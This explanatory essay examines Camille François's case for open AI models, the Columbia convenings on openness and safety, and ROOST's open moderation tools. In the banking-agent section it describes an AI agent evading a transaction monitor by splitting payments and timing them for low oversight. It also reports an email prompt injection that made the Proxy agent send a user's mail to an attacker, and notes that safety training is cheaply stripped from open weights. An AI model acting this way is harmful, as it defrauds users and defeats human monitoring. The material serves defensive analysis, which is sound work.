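# Camille François on how openness and AI safety can support each other

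## The 2023 open letter and the public-interest case for openness

AI developers disagree about how much of a finished system to release. Some publish the model for anyone to download, while others keep it on their own servers and sell access. Opponents of publication fear that criminals or hostile states will misuse the model. Defenders hold that wide access lets more people find and fix what is wrong with AI. Camille François defends publication, and the shortest statement of her case is an open letter she helped draft in October 2023.

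François is a professor of practice at Columbia University and the founding president of ROOST, a non-profit that builds open-source safety software. According to her profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, she was a principal researcher at Google, chief innovation officer at the social network analysis company Graphika, and senior director for trust and safety at the mobile game maker Niantic. Trust and safety is the profession that protects users of running online services from abuse, exploitation and illegal content. She keeps that perspective in her later writing on AI, where she considers the deployed product as much as the model inside it. She drafted and signed most of that writing with others, chiefly Mark Surman of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, so it is better evidence of what she endorses than of her own wording.

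### Open and closed models

A language model's weights are a very long list of numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. François and Surman (2025), in *The Freedom to Create?*, compare them to dials that turn during training until the predictions come out right. Outsiders have no access to the weights of a closed model. They send text to the developer's computers and get text back, and the developer can refuse a request, close an account or replace the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its data and code are public. People with a copy can run it on private hardware, where the developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it.

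Modification usually means fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own records to make it better at medical language. Someone else might use the same technique to make that model stop refusing dangerous requests.

"Open-source AI" is a stricter and disputed label. The short definition that accompanies the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) requires terms that let users freely use, study, modify and share a system. Studying or changing a system thoroughly takes code and information about the training data as well as weights, but many releases include only the weights. François and Surman concede that companies often publish only the finished model as open source, withholding the data and even the training software, and that such models are "still incredibly opaque".

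Much of the argument depends on marginal risk, the harm that an open release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, web search or other existing tools. If a search engine already returns the same instructions for a fraud, an open model that repeats them adds little risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a procedure for assessing marginal risk. An analyst first specifies the threat and establishes the risk and defences that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence of what the open model adds, assesses how hard the added risk is to defend against, and identifies the assumptions behind the answer. When they applied this procedure to earlier studies of disinformation, biological weapons, cyberattacks, scams and non-consensual intimate imagery, they found that most had not clearly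 assessed marginal risk. This finding does not show that open models add no risk, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models and defences changed.

### The letter and its argument

The AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park at the start of November 2023, prompted the letter. According to Mozilla's February 2025 blog post *ROOST*, several governments and large AI laboratories had centred the debate on existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and were proposing limits on open-source AI. François, Surman and Ayah Bdeir, who was then also at Mozilla, drafted a reply, according to *Openness as Antidote*, an unsigned page from Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics.

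The result, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, runs to about 350 words and has 1,821 signatures, with François's name first. Other signatories include the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier, and serving ministers from France and Taiwan. Some had a commercial interest in the question. Yann LeCun worked at Meta and Arthur Mensch at Mistral, which both publish open-weight models. Others, such as Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, came from groups critical of the large technology companies. The breadth of the list mattered politically, but it is weak evidence about safety.

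The signatories first concede their opponents' main point, that malicious people can abuse open models and ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. They reply that the same holds for proprietary technology. This is true but settles little, because two products can both be abused and still differ in how often it happens, how bad it is and what anyone can do about it afterwards. The comparison has to be one of marginal risk, and the letter contains no data for making it. On 7 November, Surman and François went further in *A Third Way on AI*, writing that proprietary technologies are "just as likely to be abused". They appealed to the history of the internet in general and gave no figures. They also did not discuss that the developer of a closed model can cut an abuser off, which the publisher of weights cannot do.

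Most of the case rests on the claim that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. The precedent is open-source software, where a stranger can read the code and report a flaw, the maintainers fix it, and users install the fix. Each of these steps works less well for an AI model. Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* that there seems to be no easy way to remove a piece of information from a trained model without retraining it. Even when a corrected version is released, malicious users, unlike honest ones, have no reason to switch to it.

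The claim holds up in a narrower form. Surman and François mention critical bugs that open-source work had already caught in the software used to build AI, where the old precedent applies directly. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) adds examples that concern the models themselves. One is Gemma Scope, a published set of tools for breaking a model's internal activity down into features that a person can interpret. Another is that some standard measures of accuracy require the probabilities a model attaches to its answers, so testers could not compute them for closed services such as GPT-4 that withheld those probabilities. The paper also borrows an argument from computer security, that published security tools help defenders more than attackers because attackers will often get hold of such tools anyway. This is again an argument about marginal risk.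 It holds only where attackers can already get an equivalent, which is not the case for a model that can do something no available tool can.

In the letter's sharpest sentence, the signatories reject the idea that "tight and proprietary control" of the underlying models is the *only* path to protection from large-scale harm, calling it naive at best and dangerous at worst. Refuting that idea takes just one other path that sometimes works, so a more moderate position survives, on which most models may be open while the most capable stay closed or come out in stages. Basdevant and colleagues describe a version of this position called structured access, in which a developer first offers a model through a restricted service, watches for trouble, and perhaps releases the weights after an audit. The letter's only response to this position is a general worry about concentrated power. The signatories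 do not show, or claim to have shown, that every release is safe.

The signatories also warn that rushing towards "the wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power and hurt competition. The warning is so general that it is hard to dispute, and although they appeal to history, they name no law or historical case. In November, Surman and François objected more specifically to the licensing of large language models, an idea that had surfaced around the summit. They quoted the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expected licensing to increase concentration. The reasoning is familiar from other industries: much of the cost of a licence is the same for small and large applicants, and large ones can better afford it. Surman and François still favoured well-designed regulation, which they listed first among their levers for governing AI. They also found much to like in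 President Biden's executive order of that autumn and wrote that self-regulation by AI companies "isn't really governance at all".

The letter gives three ways openness would make AI safer: by enabling independent research into what AI can do and how it causes harm; by supporting public scrutiny and helping regulators adopt tools to monitor large systems; and by lowering barriers for new developers who want to build responsible AI.

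The research route has the best support. Basdevant and colleagues point out that studying a model's inner workings requires access to its internals, and that versions saved at intervals during training let scientists track how it develops. However, a company can give vetted researchers such access without publishing anything, which the same paper lists as gated access. The argument for publishing is that gated access lets the company choose who examines its model.

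The argument that openness helps regulators requires less openness than it first appears to. Regulators who inspect AI systems with tools built on open models do not depend on the companies they inspect, and these tools require good open models but not the newest and strongest ones. The argument that openness lowers barriers to entry has a gap, because lower barriers help careless or malicious newcomers as well as responsible ones, and the letter includes no way to tell them apart.

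The signatories also disagreed about release, stating that they hold "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released". A signature is therefore evidence that someone supports openness as part of safety policy, but not that they would want a particular company to publish a particular model. The letter's last line calls openness "an antidote, not a poison". Surman and François were much less enthusiastic in their November article, which called open source and open science "neither a silver bullet nor a danger".

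### Concentrated power and Whittaker's objection

In 2023, Surman and François also made a case for openness that would hold even if openness did nothing to prevent misuse. They wrote that a handful of people in a few places determine whom AI benefits and who may use it. They pointed to Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic, Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and Google's much earlier purchase of DeepMind. They argued that open models give smaller companies and non-profits the building blocks to compete, as open-source software did in the early days of the web. Open models also let governments and public-interest groups examine the technology and point out bias or security flaws. This scrutiny is the most concrete form of the link to democracy that Columbia IGP asserts without explaining.

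François and Surman returned to the subject in 2025, using culture as their example. They argue that the permitted uses of a closed product depend on "the whims of private corporations", whereas a community can adapt an open model to its own language and values, which they call pluralism. One of their examples is the artist Jake Elwes, who further trained a facial recognition model on a thousand pictures of drag queens to raise questions about gender and surveillance. Another is from New Zealand, where Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona digitised oral histories and built a language model to preserve te reo, the Māori language. The Māori case supports something slightly different from openness, though, because Jones and Mahelona keep control of the data so that outsiders cannot exploit it. Pluralism there depends as much on the right to withhold data as on the right to share it.

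Basdevant and colleagues list fifteen possible benefits of openness and remark that a challenge to one, such as security, can leave another, such as competition, intact. But more competition does not make a misused model less harmful, and someone has to weigh the benefit against the harm.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, doubts that openness brings this gain in competition. In *Open Source*, an edited interview, Whittaker (2026) argues that AI has inherited the good reputation of open-source software without the properties that earned it. Open-source licences and practices arguably did spread power among programmers. But current AI requires enormous quantities of data, labour and computing infrastructure, and a downloadable model does not remove the need for them. Nor does it provide a distribution network, economies of scale, or the power to set the tools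 and standards that everyone else must use. Whittaker thinks that pretending otherwise distracts people from the remedies they need.

Whittaker accepts that it is useful to be able to reuse a model, run it in-house when confidentiality requires it, and examine its training data. Signal itself uses a small open model that finds faces in photos on the user's own phone so that people can blur them. But she disputes the claim that such releases reduce the dominance of the largest companies.

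In an earlier paper, quoted in Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open*, Whittaker, David Gray Widder and Sarah West go further, arguing that openness often lets the largest firms exploit the labour of developers and creators while keeping their dominance over infrastructure. Outsiders improve the company's model for free and grow used to its tools. Open Future accepts that openness can enable concentration as well as challenge it, but still favours openness. The disagreement also exists within single organisations. The AI Now Institute, one of the three groups behind the series in which Whittaker's interview appeared, had already published a chapter in 2024 that presents meaningful openness as a challenge to the few companies that restrict access to models, datasets and tools.

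François's own and co-authored texts discussed here all predate Whittaker's interview. Their best answer to it is their admission that openness has limits. Surman and François wrote in 2023 that open source "isn't a panacea" and that people can twist it "to further consolidate power". They therefore presented it alongside competition-law enforcement and new rules to restrain dominant firms before they do damage. Basdevant and colleagues conceded in 2024 that, even where models are open, costly hardware may leave access and influence with the well-resourced laboratories. A year later, François and Surman added that making something fundamentally new from an existing model requires its weights, training software and original data, and that few developers release all three.

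This accepts Whittaker's facts and treats openness as necessary but insufficient. It is a reasonable position, though more modest than the letter's, and it only partly answers her complaint about distraction. That complaint applies more to the letter, which mentions neither competition law nor the price of computing power, than to the November article, which has a section on competition law. Who would pay for the computing is also unresolved. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) addresses this question, arguing that the compromise between community and commerce that worked for operating systems and cloud software is breaking down for the largest AI models, and that open source cannot make AI democratic without public infrastructure.

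Some of the dispute can be resolved by distinguishing a supplier's power over the users of an existing model from the power to train the next one. When users run the weights on their own machines, the supplier has less power over them because it can no longer raise the price or switch the model off. Training the next model still requires an organisation with the data and computing power. A community that has fine-tuned a large company's open model no longer needs the company's service, but it still depends on the company's decision to release a successor.

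## The Columbia meetings on openness and safety

The people who signed the 2023 letter agreed that openness mattered, but not on what it consisted of. Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics discussed that question at the first Columbia Convening, on 29 February 2024. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Policy Readout*, more than 40 people from AI companies, non-profit laboratories and civil society groups attended. Ayah Bdeir and François wrote in Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* that some attendees believed in openness for its own sake, while others saw it as a means to ends such as detecting privacy harms or increasing competition.

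These goals require access to different parts of an AI system. A researcher looking for bias needs the training data, while a small company that wants to compete may need only the weights. Basdevant and colleagues, whose May 2024 paper came out of the meeting, therefore divided an AI system into parts and asked what people gain from access to each. A revised version, with François as first author, appeared in 2026 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. In the extract in The Living Library's *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, François and her co-authors say that they want to give researchers, developers and policymakers common terms, and that they deliberately offer no definitive list of requirements for openness. Leaving out such a list made the framework easier for a divided group to accept, but it also means that the framework can't settle whether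 a company should publish a particular model.

### The model and the system around it

The framework starts with the model stack, which is everything that goes into making a model, grouped into data, code and weights. The data include the huge text collection for the initial training, smaller sets of examples for fine-tuning, records of which answers people prefer, and test questions. The code includes the programs that clean the data, train the model and run it afterwards. The weights include the model's final parameters and sometimes earlier versions saved during training. A developer can publish any of these and withhold the rest.

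The system stack is the model and what surrounds it in a working product. The interface, the instructions that the developer adds to every conversation, and the records of use are above the model. The chips, storage and supporting software are below it. Documentation, licences and safeguards can apply to any part, so a developer might remove abusive text from the training data, fine-tune the model to refuse certain requests, and put a content safety filter on its answers.

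Suppose that a small company builds a homework chatbot on somebody else's open-weight model. Its parts might look like this:

| Part | What happens to it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The supplier publishes them | Open |
| Training data | The supplier describes them in general terms and keeps them | Closed |
| Code that runs the model | The company uses a free public library | Open |
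| Standing instructions | The company keeps them secret | Closed |
| Content safety filter | The company uses one with published weights | Open |
| Interface | The company owns the code | Closed |
| Records of conversations | The company keeps them private to protect pupils | Closed |

Asking whether this chatbot as a whole is open would not be very useful, which is why Surman describes openness as a gradient in Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI*. The word doesn't quite describe the framework, because a gradient is a single scale. One chatbot may have open data and closed instructions while another has the reverse, and neither is simply more open. Not everyone at the meeting wanted to give up a yes-or-no answer. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) took part while it was drafting a definition that would give one.

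The chatbot also illustrates why Basdevant and colleagues regard safety measures as part of the system rather than the model. If another company put the same weights into an anonymous companion app with no filter, a child using that app would be at greater risk. The model also has little information about the context in which it is used. If someone requests a message telling customers to confirm their bank details, it cannot determine whether the request comes from a bank or a fraudster. Basdevant and colleagues do accept that some content, such as AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented, is dangerous in itself.

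System-level safety is sound advice for a company that wants its own product to be safe, but it is an incomplete argument for publishing models, because whoever downloads the weights builds the next system and decides whether it has a filter. Basdevant and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in an appendix on disputed questions. They report that safety researchers had shown that existing methods of training a model to refuse requests are "worthless" once its weights are public, since a malicious person can undo that training very cheaply. They list how to deal with the removal of safeguards as an unresolved question. The 2026 article restates the principle, and Columbia IGP summarises it as a call to examine deployment, moderation and governance alongside the model, although a publisher of weights can examine only the deployments it knows about.

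### The second meeting

The second Columbia Convening took place in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, the day before a meeting of the government-backed AI safety institutes. Twelve people spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background paper, and more than 45 experts attended in person. François and 19 co-authors published the proceedings in June 2025. The authors included employees of Meta, Mistral and Google DeepMind, as well as academics and a researcher from the AI Now Institute.

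The proceedings consist of expert judgement and maps of the available tools. Nobody measured whether an open system does less harm than a comparable closed one, for example by building the same chatbot on both kinds of model and counting the failures. So when the authors write that they "find" that openness can enhance safety, they are reporting a view the group shared. Mozilla and Columbia, which paid for and hosted the meeting, had also campaigned for that view.

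The group settled on five priorities for research:

1. ways for affected communities to take part in designing safety systems;
2. content safety filters that are easier to adapt and that handle more than text;
3. open safety software for every stage of building a product;
4. the safety of agents, which are AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf;
5. harms that the usual definitions of safety leave out.

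The fifth priority mostly concerns people who never use the product. François and colleagues compare it with car safety, where a rule may protect only the driver or also pedestrians, and a bigger car can be safer for its buyer but more dangerous for others. Their AI examples include policing and military targeting.

The paper's first example of how openness helps safety is the inspection of a model's internals. Besides published tools for interpreting a model's activity, it cites representation engineering, a technique for finding and altering the patterns inside a model that correspond to a trait such as honesty. According to the paper, this technique produced an 18% improvement on a standard test of truthfulness. That is a real gain from access to the internals, though it came from one technique on one test.

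Access to output probabilities also helps with evaluation. Suppose a tester wants to know how well a model detects hateful messages. If the model gives a probability with each verdict, the tester can vary the cut-off for calling a message hateful and measure, at each setting, how many hateful messages the model detects and how many of its flags are wrong. If a service returns only "hateful" or "not hateful", the tester can measure this at only one cut-off.

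Control over safety tools matters most when the model changes. The developer of a closed model can update it without warning, and a filter that a customer had adjusted to the old model's mistakes may miss the new ones. A company with its own copy of the weights decides when to switch, but it also has to do more of the safety work. François and colleagues admit that most closed models come with some safeguards, while developers who use open models must assemble theirs from tools that often duplicate each other or don't work together. For now, a closed model may well be the safer choice for a small team in a hurry.

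The paper takes the argument that published security tools favour defenders from officials at CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. The officials hedged when they extended the argument to AI, writing that they could not anticipate all its potential uses.

Community input is the most distinctive part of the proceedings. People who live with a system notice failures that its developers miss, and they have less reason to keep quiet about them. A community might write a plain text file about its customs and needs for developers to put in a chatbot's standing instructions, or sample questions and good answers for fine-tuning. The proceedings also call for better ways for outsiders to report incidents, which François had addressed with Sasha Costanza-Chock in a 2022 conference paper on paying people to find harmful flaws in algorithms. They warn that participation can turn into unpaid labour,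 but also cite research on blood donation in which payment made people less willing to give.

Much of this could happen with closed models too if their developers agreed, but open weights let a community do it without anyone's agreement. Engineers of safety-critical systems also require traceability, a record of where every component of a system came from. In the proceedings, François and colleagues accept that either open publication or an audit of a closed model could provide it.

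### A banking agent and a survey of filters

The clearest illustration of system-level safety in the proceedings is a hypothetical AI agent at a bank. It can look at account balances, save payment details as a template, and set up rules that make payments automatically. None of these abilities would worry a reviewer. A transfer of $30,000 would set off an alert, so the agent studies the account's activity, saves several smaller payments, and schedules three transfers of $9,999 in quick succession at 3 a.m., when monitoring is lowest. The bank's software checks each payment and approves it because it is below the limit, so $29,997 leaves the account.

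A filter that checks one action at a time can't catch this, however accurate it is, because no single action breaks a rule. Adding up all the transfers from an account over a day would stop this scheme, but the agent could spread the payments over a week or several accounts. François and colleagues therefore call for classifiers that examine an agent's whole sequence of actions, and suggest that a second agent might watch the first.

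The example applies equally to open and closed agents, but they differ in who can monitor them. A company that hosts an agent sees everything the agent does and can pause it. If a thief runs an agent on a private computer, only the bank can notice the pattern.

However, hosting did not guarantee much protection in early 2025. The proceedings describe Proxy, a web agent from the company Convergence, which came with no defences. Co-author Sayash Kapoor found that a single email with hidden instructions could make Proxy summarise all the user's emails and send them to an attacker. OpenAI's Operator watched for such instructions, asked the user to approve important actions, and required the user to keep the page open on sensitive sites such as banks. Each of these checks makes the agent safer but less useful, since people want agents so they don't have to supervise every step.

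For ordinary chatbots, the usual system-level safeguard is a content safety filter. An input filter checks the user's message before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Both have to be quick, so a developer may run a small filter during the chat and check the stored records later with a larger, slower one.

The paper compares 20 filters that developers can use with open models. Nineteen handled only text, and one also handled images. Thirteen worked only in English. Two could give a reason for their decisions. Without a reason, a developer can't easily tell whether a block was sensible or a mistake, and a user gets a stock refusal. Not all the filters were very open themselves, as only four came with their training data.

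For performance, the comparison mostly refers readers to documents from each filter's own developers, so it shows what the filters accept and cover but not which works best. Filters are likely to make more mistakes on some subjects and languages than on others. Early versions of Perspective, Google's tool for scoring abusive comments, rated comments as more toxic when they contained words such as "Black", "Muslim" or "gay", because those words had often appeared in abusive examples during training. Later researchers found that it also scored German text more harshly than text in other languages. A homework chatbot in Hamburg that used such a filter might refuse harmless questions, and the comparison listed no suitable filter for a chatbot that took spoken questions in Swahili. The comparison notes that the choice of filters had already changed by the time it was published.

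### The attackers left out

The proceedings cover accidents, careless deployment and deliberate misuse by people with little skill, such as a pupil who pastes a well-known trick from the internet to get round a chatbot's refusals. They exclude attacks by motivated, experienced adversaries, such as a specialist who poisons a model's training data or plants a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour.

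François and colleagues give two reasons for leaving advanced attacks to a separate discussion. They set out to help developers who build products with open models, and defending against advanced attacks takes different techniques and tools. They also think the debate about openness had concentrated on malicious people and neglected casual abuse and the mistakes of well-meaning developers, which they say account for many of today's most pressing AI risks. In one of their examples, medical transcription software inserted violent language and imaginary treatments into patients' records. No attacker was involved, and a filter for hate speech or weapons would have missed the imaginary treatments.

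The example is a good one, and such harms were indeed neglected. The claim about which risks are most pressing has weaker support. Its cited source is a review of how well existing tests cover ethical and social risks, and it does not count harms or compare their severity. Even frequency counts would not be enough to rank the risks, because if skilled misuse is rare but can kill many people, it may deserve more attention than a common nuisance.

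Once a model's weights are public, it is also hard to separate skilled users from unskilled ones. One competent person can remove the model's safeguards and upload the altered version, which an unskilled person can then download. A capable model can also supply some of the expertise its user lacks. The authors' map of tools lists Tampering Attack Resistance, a method for building safeguards that resist removal, but they do not assess how well it works. They acknowledge that their focus left important risks and known harms unaddressed, and they planned further workshops.

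This limits what the proceedings can add to the 2023 letter. Their summary describes the letter as calling openness an antidote for both safety and security. The proceedings later distinguish the two words, using "security" for protection against intentional misuse. Most of what follows concerns safety in the narrower sense, which excludes such misuse. Critics of open release fear above all that a capable adversary will take a powerful model and remove its safeguards. The second Columbia Convening did not try to answer them, so evidence on that kind of misuse has to come from elsewhere.

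### An objection from system safety

Paris and Rismani (2025) make a different criticism in *When Openness Fails*, using the methods of system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents and developed around complex machines such as aircraft and cars. Its practitioners look for danger in how parts, people and institutions interact. For example, a car's brakes and self-driving software may each work as designed, yet the car may fail to stop in time because the software allows too little distance.

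Paris and Rismani argue that openness can fail in the same way. They distinguish the properties of a release, such as its licence, from the actions it makes possible and the effects people hope for. Most frameworks check only one of these. For example, a licence may permit everyone to modify a model even though hardly anyone can afford to do so.

They consider an imaginary case in which an organisation publishes the weights, code and training data of a language model for a minority's dialect, hoping that local developers and schools will adapt it and become more independent. Even with every part open, the plan can go wrong in several ways. The community may lack money or expertise, or the law may restrict its digital infrastructure. People may not know that "open source" means they can download the model and change it. Another organisation may own the training data and refuse to publish later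 versions. Or the schools may adapt the model but be unable to maintain it without constant help from its original developer, which leaves them about as dependent as before.

Paris and Rismani criticise openness frameworks in general. They cite the Columbia framework only on how AI differs from ordinary software, and it can address part of their criticism. It covers data licences and infrastructure as well as weights, so someone using it would probably notice the problem with the dataset and some of the problem with cost. The second meeting's work on community input is relevant to the exclusion of local people.

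Other parts of the criticism hold. The framework describes a release at one moment and doesn't cover what its intended users understand or whether they can keep it running. It is also inconsistent, because Basdevant and colleagues insist that safety depends on the whole system in its setting, yet they assess openness part by part. They could fairly reply that they only set out to describe openness and that others must judge its effects. But then a long list of open parts is no evidence that openness has made anyone safer or more independent.

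Paris and Rismani have no such evidence either, because their case is fictional and they do not turn their lessons into a test. Such a test would have to follow a published model for several years and record who adapted it and who was still running it at the end.

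## ROOST and open-source safety tools

Participants at the second Columbia meeting called for open safety software that small developers could use. Three months later, François launched ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) to build it. ROOST maintains the software and gives it away, but does not host a platform or run a moderation service.

### A market failure in safety software

Any service that lets strangers post text or images will eventually attract spam, fraud, harassment and child sexual abuse material. Large companies write their own software to deal with them, while small ones buy a vendor's product, make do with spreadsheets, or go without.

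Buying safety tools also has risks, as Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025) recounts. The chat service Discord was a customer of Smyte, a start-up that scanned other companies' content for abuse. Twitter bought Smyte in 2018 and cut off its customers 30 minutes after announcing the deal. Discord then had to build its own tools. Its chief legal officer, Clint Smith, pointed out that companies such as Snap and Reddit had already built the same ones.

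In *Launching ROOST*, François writes of "a market failure around safety technology" but doesn't explain it. High prices alone would not be a market failure. A better argument is that harm spreads between platforms. In Discord's *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety*, ROOST's board chair writes that threats can develop on poorly protected small platforms and later reach larger ones. A small service therefore pays the full cost of a safety tool but gets only part of the benefit, so it is likely to buy too little protection. Software is also expensive to write and almost free to copy, so it is wasteful for every company to write its own.

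François also objects to how few organisations control the existing tools. In Project Liberty's *A turning point for online safety* (2025), she calls the systems behind online safety "centralized, gate-kept and fragile", a view she based on a year of conversations with smaller platforms and developers. She made the same complaint in January 2026 in *Open Source Safety Tools for Everyone (with Camille François)*, an episode of the Revolution.Social podcast, adding that threats to children online were far ahead of the defences and that open source was "a hack to build faster together". She gave no figures either time, but the Smyte story fits her description.

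Columbia's Institute of Global Politics incubated ROOST, which launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 with $28 million in initial funding. Its founding industry partners were Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox. Its founding philanthropic partners included the Knight Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and organisations linked to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In Columbia SIPA (2025), François describes the aim as a move from centralised solutions to "open, collaborative frameworks".

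ROOST supplies tools and lets each service set its own rules. Juliet Shen, its head of product, calls this "tools for your rules" in an Off Protocol interview, *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*. The title is a saying that Shen attributes to François.

### Osprey and Coop

Osprey looks for suspicious behaviour. Discord wrote it for its own use and donated it to ROOST, which released version 1.0 in January 2026. A service feeds Osprey a stream of events, such as log-ins, new accounts and posts, with details like the time and the internet address. Osprey checks each event against rules the service's staff have written. When a rule matches, Osprey can label the account or signal the service to act. Staff can also search the events for a pattern and turn what they find into a new rule.

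Chang's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* describes a rule against T-shirt spam on Bluesky, a social network that had about 39 million users in September 2025. If an account is new, comes from a country on a high-risk list and uses a known spam domain, Osprey labels it a spammer. The rule is about 20 lines long, and an analyst can write it without waiting for an engineer.

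According to Chang, Osprey handles more than 45 million events and triggers over 100,000 enforcement actions a day at Bluesky. The safety team now writes 22 rules a month, up from 13, and saves an estimated $70,000 a year on data storage. These figures measure volume, speed and cost, but Chang gives no error rate, so nobody outside Bluesky can tell how many of the actions targeted the right accounts. If 1% were mistaken, Bluesky would wrongly penalise someone about 1,000 times a day. In *Osprey 1.1.0*, Shen announced that the July 2026 release keeps a record of every rule evaluation, which should make such mistakes easier to trace. The performance figure in that announcement is again the number of events.

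Coop handles the cases that need a person. ROOST bought the code from a start-up called Cove, reworked it so that anyone could run it, and released version 1.0 in June 2026. ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0* describes how a post moves through the system:

1. The service sends Coop the post, with information about its author and context.
2. Coop collects scores from the detection tools that the service has connected.
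3. The service's rules either trigger an automatic action or send the post to a queue for human review.
4. A reviewer looks at the post, the author's history and the scores, and chooses an action.
5. Coop sends the decision back to the service, which deletes the post or takes some other step.

Coop can show images in grey, blur them and mute videos, because reviewers spend their days looking at disturbing material. To detect child abuse images, it can compare a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. A new image has no fingerprint on record, so Coop can also request a score from a Google classifier. Reviewers can then report the material directly to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

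ROOST's *Coop 1.0* presents this as the first free way for any organisation to review and report such material from end to end. That is true of the review software, but some of the detection depends on outside services. Google's classifier is closed, though free to organisations that Google approves, and the fingerprint databases require credentials. François (2025), in *ROOST in Review*, acknowledges that some of the most urgently needed open building blocks, especially for child safety, remain unavailable. ROOST reported "repeated pleas" from users for an openly licensed classifier that detects new abuse images. Until one exists, a small service that uses Coop relies on a large company for the hardest part of detection, and that company could withdraw its help, as Twitter did.

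The evidence of adoption is encouraging but comes mostly from ROOST and its partners. Kyodo, a messaging platform whose users have sent over 150 million messages, runs Coop for less than $200 a month, according to Shen. ROOST writes that Coop caught previously undetected threats at Kyodo, but does not say how many. Another adopter, which ROOST does not name, estimates that its annual spending on safety tools fell by about 95%. ROOST's board chair writes that more than 360 million people use platforms that have open safety tools, though most of them may never have encountered a threat that the tools stopped.

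ROOST's release announcements for Osprey and Coop include no detection or error rates. This is partly reasonable because accuracy depends on the rules and classifiers each service adds. On 10 November 2026, ROOST announced independent research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into how accurately existing tools detect child sexual abuse material. This research should provide some of the missing evidence.

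### A filter that reads the policy

The third tool is a content safety filter. Developers usually train such a filter on thousands of examples that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden. The filter has to infer the policy from these labels, so changing the policy requires retraining. Gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released with ROOST in October 2025, takes the policy itself as an input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to classify posts about cheating. The forum writes down what counts as cheating and gives the model that text along with each post. The model returns a decision and its reasoning. If it keeps flagging jokes about cheating, the forum can add an exception to the policy and try again the same day.

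Few filters in the Columbia survey could explain their decisions, so a model that shows its reasoning is an advance. A moderator who reads the reasoning can see where the model misinterpreted the policy. But the model generates this reasoning too, and it may not reflect what drove the decision.

Of ROOST's three tools, only gpt-oss-safeguard has published test results. OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right under all of them. The larger version scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Requiring the model to be right under every policy lowers the score. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only about 47% of the time. On ToxicChat, a public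 test built from users' questions to a chatbot, gpt-oss-safeguard did slightly worse than GPT-5.

OpenAI names two limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard. A filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate, and the model may be too slow and expensive to run on everything people post. To reduce the cost of running its internal version, OpenAI first uses a small, fast filter to pick out content that deserves a closer look. Smaller models have since joined the collection that ROOST maintains, including Musubi's PolicyLM, which also reads a written policy and scores a post in several categories at once.

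### Why people still review the flags

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when harmful messages are rare. If 1,000 of a service's 1,000,000 messages are harmful, a filter that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 900 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones.

| | Harmful messages | Harmless messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
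| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are right, or about 8%. If the service deleted every flagged message automatically, it would delete 11 harmless messages for each harmful one. If it also reported the senders to the authorities, most of the people it reported would be innocent. If the filter wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless messages, nearly half of its flags would be right.

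Coop's review queue exists for this situation, and Shen says in the Off Protocol interview that human judgement will always be necessary. At 30 seconds a message, reviewing those 10,890 flags would take about 91 hours. Free software saves a small service the licence fee, but the service still has to pay its reviewers, and their wages may be the larger cost.

At Bluesky, 100,000 automated actions a day would be too many to review one by one, so people there mainly write the rules and handle appeals and difficult cases. Automatic action is easier to justify when the rule is narrow and the penalty is mild and reversible, such as a temporary label on a suspected T-shirt seller.

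### Whether open defences help abusers

Many people in trust and safety worry that publishing defences teaches abusers to get round them. ROOST's *Stop Reinventing in Isolation*, a conference talk from February 2026, acknowledged that this worry had long made openness taboo in the profession. But it argued that "security through obscurity", or relying on attackers not to know how a system works, is not a valid defence.

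ROOST's *Open by Design* answers more specifically that the public code provides the machinery for detecting, labelling and routing content but does not reveal the signals a particular platform uses. Osprey works this way. A spammer who reads its code learns that a service could count how many accounts share an internet address, but not whether Bluesky does so or how many accounts it tolerates. Each service runs its own copy and keeps its own data. Cryptographers similarly publish the method and keep the key secret. A moderation rule is harder to keep secret than a key, however, because an abuser learns something about it each time a post is blocked or gets through.

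How much stays secret also depends on what services choose to reveal. Chang's article describes the conditions of a T-shirt rule then in use, so a seller who read it would know to switch to a new domain. OpenAI has also published teen-safety policies through ROOST for others to adapt, although it notes that they do not reflect the full extent of its internal policies.

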